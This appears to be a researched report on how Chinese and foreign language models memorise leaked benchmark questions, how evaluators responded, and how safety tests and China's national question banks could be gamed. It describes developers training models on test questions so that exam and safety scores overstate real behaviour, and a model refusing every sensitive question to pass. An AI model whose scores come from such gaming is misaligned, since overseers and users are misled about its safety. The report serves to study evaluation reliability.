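| Yi 6B | 67.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 56.2% | 62.9% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 55.1% | 58.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.2% | 46.1% |

Mistral, a French model trained mainly on English, did no better on the leaked questions, which suggests that they weren't simply easier. Yi's 14-point advantage therefore looks at least partly like memorisation. On MMLU, Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any group of models. Whether a question appears online is thus a poor guide to how much it inflated a particular score, because developers may have filtered it out, or the model may have seen it without remembering it.

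### Chinese and foreign models

Those results come from models that are now old. More recent tests show contamination in non-Chinese models too, though some Chinese models have unusually bad cases.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested whether six models could fill in hidden parts of MMLU questions. The estimated contamination rates were 76.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 76.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 73.7% for Qwen3-235B. The rates for the American models were slightly lower, at 72.9% for GPT-4o, 69.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66.1% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures include partial matches, some of which a knowledgeable model could guess, so they are probably too high for all six.

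*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs of contamination in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on popular mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection from MATH, and reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested how reliable such completion tests are. When models were given the first 80% of a problem, even exact matching flagged 6.2% of attempts on a 2026 contest that postdated every model tested, because the last few words were easy to guess. When they were given 60%, it flagged none. Anand, who works at Meta, then counted only the problems for which a model's completion closely matched the original and those of models from other families mostly did not. That left 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but no more than 1.6% for any of the Qwen3, DeepSeek or American Olmo models.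 DeepSeek's low figure is weak evidence that its models were uncontaminated, because the ones tested were built on Qwen2.5-Math and may have lost the exact wording of the problems while still benefiting from that model's exposure to them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found more direct evidence in November 2026. It tested four Chinese base models on 20 benchmarks. Base models have been pre-trained but not trained further as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one new question, and could keep writing after its answer. The paper counted a leak only if the model then wrote out a different test question in full, with the correct answer.

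Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K. It recited some questions in their published order, including a typing error. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, but DeepSeek's model only 9.1% and Tencent's 6.7%. Marking every leaked question wrong changed the average scores as follows:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
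|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE dropped from first to last after the adjustment, which is harsh because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The leak itself is hard to dispute. Reciting questions in order suggests that the training data contained a copy of the benchmark file, but somebody could have added it on purpose or collected it with other public files, so the leak doesn't show that Baidu's engineers disobeyed Robin Li's instruction not to compete for rankings. The test included no foreign models, so it can't show whether ERNIE is worse than its American counterparts, but the gap between Baidu and DeepSeek suggests that developers have a good deal of control over such leaks.

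## What did evaluators change, and do safety tests have the same weakness?

In response to contamination, some evaluators began checking models before listing their scores, while others replaced fixed tests with questions that developers couldn't see in advance.

### Checking the models

CMMLU, an exam benchmark covering 67 subjects, publishes its test questions with the answers, so its leaderboard relied even more on developers' honesty than C-Eval's did. On 16 December 2023 its makers introduced checks for models that the public could not try. According to the project page of Li, Zhang and colleagues' *CMMLU* (2023), the developer of such a model sends in its test code, and the CMMLU team verifies the result. The team also checks that the model can follow basic instructions and looks for signs of contamination. The instruction check is presumably meant to catch models trained so narrowly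 on exams that they can do little else.

The team doesn't explain how it looks for contamination. Perplexity and option-shuffling tests need token probabilities, which a developer may not provide. A completion test needs only the model's text output, but it failed to flag Aquila2.

Models open to the public are exempt from the rule. In a version of the leaderboard last updated in December 2024, sixteen of them ranked above GPT-4 when given five examples. Three of the sixteen had only seven or eight billion parameters. Anyone can rerun these models to confirm their scores, but this doesn't detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score again.

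### Changing the questions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued in *CLEVA* that withholding the answers, as C-Eval did, still left a high risk of accidental contamination. Evaluators could instead keep the whole test private and have developers hand over their models, but many companies consider their models too confidential for that. CLEVA, a platform from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai AI Laboratory, sends questions through a model's API, the connection other software uses to send it prompts, and collects the answers itself, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the model.

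Each round uses a different sample from a pool of 9 million prompts. The team made these from 370,000 test items by altering the text and writing several prompt templates for each test. Having several templates also makes it harder for a developer to raise its score by choosing the prompt that suits its model best.

However, each item has about 24 prompts, so a new sample may include a variant of a question that a developer has already seen. Only a third of the data was new, and models may have trained on the rest before CLEVA existed. Sampling also makes the ranking less certain. The team chose samples large enough to rank any two models correctly at least 70% of the time, but for two close competitors the ranking may not be much better than chance.

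*C2LEVA* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to CLEVA, points out that "new" questions are not always unseen, because a recent web page may repeat old test material. Its team therefore used Meta's Llama-3-8B to screen new questions and discarded those that seemed to be in its training data. They also put hidden markers in some of the published questions, so that they might be able to detect a model trained on them. The markers can lower a model's score, so the team could use them on only part of the test.

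### LLMEval-Fair's 30-month study

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 60 models between June 2023 and December 2025. The team, at Fudan University, collected 78,009 questions from university final exams and postgraduate entrance exams, then used a language model to expand them into a private bank of more than 220,000. For example, one multiple-choice question about binary trees became four true-or-false questions, one for each option.

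Each test consists of 1,000 questions from the bank, spread evenly over ten disciplines, so a developer that records them all sees less than half a percent of the bank. The platform sends each question only after the model has answered the previous one. According to LLMEval, the project's website, models from the same institution get different questions each time. The project normally publishes every completed result, according to the online notes to *LLMEval-Fair*, so a company can't privately try many versions and list only the best, as it could on C-Eval.

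GPT-4o gives each answer 0 to 3 points for correctness and explanation, and the team converts the total to a score out of 100. The leading models scored close to 90, with ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro highest at 93.7. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a ceiling on what current models know, but the same pattern would appear if the questions models still miss were flawed or badly graded.

ChatGLM2-6B had nearly matched ChatGPT on C-Eval, but on LLMEval-Fair's private questions it scored 39.6, 12.3 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The change from multiple choice to written answers may explain part of the difference. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 did better, scoring 70.3, above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (62.0) and a little below GPT-4 Turbo (73.6). These scores support Robin Li's claim that the model was on par with GPT-4, at least for academic questions in Chinese.

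Zhang and colleagues also concluded that static benchmarks, which use the same questions every time, suffer from severe contamination. They had two kinds of evidence. First, they compared their ranking of six models with C-Eval's. Then they hid part of each question and counted how often a model could fill it in, using 1,000 questions and three attempts at each. The table shows the five models that appear in both comparisons:

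| Model | Rank on LLMEval-Fair | Rank on C-Eval | C-Eval completions | Private-bank completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 4 | 136 | 80 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 3 | 1 | 117 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 5 | 72 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 224 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 6 | 62 | 48 |

All five models completed more questions from C-Eval than from the private bank, as one would expect if C-Eval had leaked. But Claude also completed 179 of the private questions, so many of the completions must be skilful guesses, unless the private questions had leaked too. A sixth model, OpenAI's o3-mini, completed fewer from C-Eval than from the private bank.

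The rankings are weaker evidence, because six models are too few to rule out chance. C-Eval and LLMEval-Fair put four of the fifteen possible pairs of models in a different order. The team argued that Claude and Doubao ranked higher on C-Eval than on LLMEval-Fair because they had the highest completion rates. But in the team's own figures, DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao and still ranked lower on C-Eval than on LLMEval-Fair. The study makes a good case for using fresh questions, but it doesn't show how much contamination distorted C-Eval's ranking.

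### What private tests cost

While the bank was private, outsiders could not check its questions, and they could not check SuperCLUE's either. Zhang and colleagues have since published all 220,000 questions. Outsiders can now inspect them, but developers can also train on them, so the team has to keep writing new ones. An evaluator can allow some outside checking and still limit training on current questions by publishing each set after replacing it, as SuperCLUE's makers promised to do in 2023.

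Writing good questions takes expert labour. The Fudan team paid $48,700 to the experts who prepared and cleaned its data, and set aside another $10,000 for people to check the grading. These are small sums for an AI company, but a university team has to find more money every time it renews the question bank.

Model judges also make mistakes. The team compared three of them with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o averaged about 0.9 across 13 models, but ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 depending on which model's answers it graded. Doubao and Gemini averaged only between 0.4 and 0.5. The three judges agreed much more closely on how the models ranked than on individual answers, which is reassuring because a leaderboard ranks models.

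The team also checked whether judges favoured models from their own company. It found differences of at most 0.12 on the three-point scale and treated them as negligible. But 0.12 out of 3 is four points out of 100, which is more than the gap between the first model and the sixth.

### Three safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks score how a model handles harmful, illegal or manipulative requests, or how well it follows stated values. They need new questions as much as exams do, but two of the three that Jeffrey Ding reviewed in mid-2025 had stopped changing. His findings are in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*:

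| Benchmark | Organisation | First released | Status in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE | September 2023 | Last updated in January 2024 |
| Flames | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University | November 2023 | Last updated in December 2023 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | April 2024 | New results every quarter |

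SuperCLUE was still active, posting about its other benchmarks at least weekly. CAICT, a government-affiliated think tank, did much better. In the last quarter of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images or other media, with several attack methods. It did not publish which company earned which score.

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh a word and said he might have missed some work. In December 2024, for instance, SuperCLUE had published a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Ding added that developers can sometimes run a benchmark without its makers, and that Chinese companies might come to rely on international safety tests instead.

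He had also written that CAICT's tests were becoming narrower, because its update for early 2025 covered only hallucination (models making things up). He withdrew that claim in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, after finding that CAICT had also tested 15 models for safety in writing code in July 2025. Two were from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu. CAICT rated two of the 15 models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Most of the results it reported were still anonymous.

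CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 round of tests. It planned to hold the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. The tests cover AI smartphones and platforms for developing models, among other things.

### Could companies game a safety test?

The methods that raise an exam score could raise a safety score too. A developer that knows the harmful requests in a test can train its model to refuse them, but the model may still comply if someone rewords them. Developers have plenty of time to do this with benchmarks such as Flames, which came out in 2023 and has not changed since. The questions can also enter training data by accident, as GSM8K's did at BAAI.

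Training on harmful requests is a normal and legitimate way to make a model safer, and it works well if the model learns to recognise similar requests. But if the evaluator then measures safety with the same requests, the score no longer shows how the model will respond to new ones.

Companies have had less reason to chase safety scores than general rankings. CAICT's results were anonymous, so companies had nothing to advertise. But safety scores have some publicity value when the model is named. Ding found a September 2024 article on the Chinese site Sohu that highlighted the SuperCLUE-Safety results of AndesGPT, a model from the phone maker OPPO.

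CAICT's certificates could have more value, since a company can show one to customers. A certificate rewards passing, so a company gains little by improving its model once it has passed, but one that expects to fall just short has a strong incentive to prepare for the exact test. Companies with weak models can also avoid an embarrassing result by not registering, which would make the industry look safer in the published results than it is.

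### Question banks under the national standard

Chinese companies also test for safety because they need approval to launch a public service. This gives them a different incentive from a leaderboard, because a company that fails may be unable to sell its product.

The current national standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other AI companies helped draft it. Its purposes include supporting the registration of AI services. An appendix, which the drafters labelled "for reference", describes three banks of test questions:

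| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for unsafe content | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The first bank covers 31 types of risk, such as incitement to subvert state power, gender discrimination and breaches of privacy. "Safety" here therefore includes political censorship as well as protection from harm. A company could pass the refusal test by making its model refuse every sensitive question, but the model would then fail on the third bank, which contains questions it should answer.

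The standard also calls for updates to all three banks at least once a month, far more often than SuperCLUE-Safety or Flames are updated. But it sets no minimum number of new questions, so a company could comply by changing only a few.

The standard also recommends that developers build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is sensible as long as the final test uses different questions. But the sections on the training bank and the test banks don't require developers to keep the banks separate. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 80% of unfamiliar questions and to every question it was trained on. If half the test questions were also in its training data, it would score 90% and pass.

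Companies may know many of the safety test questions because they write them. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that China's internet regulator had companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions.

The regulator's own test is harder to prepare for. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an unnamed person whose company failed the first time, was given no clear explanation, consulted its peers and passed the second time. The person called this "a bit of guessing and adjusting", which resembles Robin Li's account of leaderboard-chasing. Secrecy made the test harder to memorise, but the company still had a reason to aim at it. The company also could not easily fix the underlying fault without knowing why it had failed.

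A company subject to these rules also has a reason to make its model behave well outside the test. The standard requires it to monitor the service and handle user complaints, so a model that passed only because it was prepared for the questions could soon cause trouble. By contrast, a model that performs worse in everyday use than its leaderboard rank suggests might only disappoint customers. The company's incentive is strongest for failures that users or officials will notice, such as a politically sensitive answer, and weaker for rare or well-hidden ones.

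The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard said it was unclear how far the government could enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### Who has made this argument in China?

Li, Wong and colleagues come closest to connecting leaderboard-chasing with safety tests. C2LEVA warns that some developers might deliberately train on a test and go unnoticed until new questions come out. It adds that existing defences might soon fail for tests of human values, because the data are expensive or scarce. The benchmark includes tests for disinformation and copyright violations, which it protects from contamination as it does its other tests. The earlier CLEVA also included tests for harmful behaviour in its changing samples.

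Their warning is about what could happen, and isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has trained on a safety test. Neither is Ding's review, which covers how often the benchmarks changed, not what the models had trained on. The comparison between certificates and leaderboard ranks, and the concern about the national standard's question banks, are inferences from the incentives and the rules. An evaluator could test them by giving a certified model new versions of the questions it had passed. A sharp drop in its score would suggest that it had learned the original questions.
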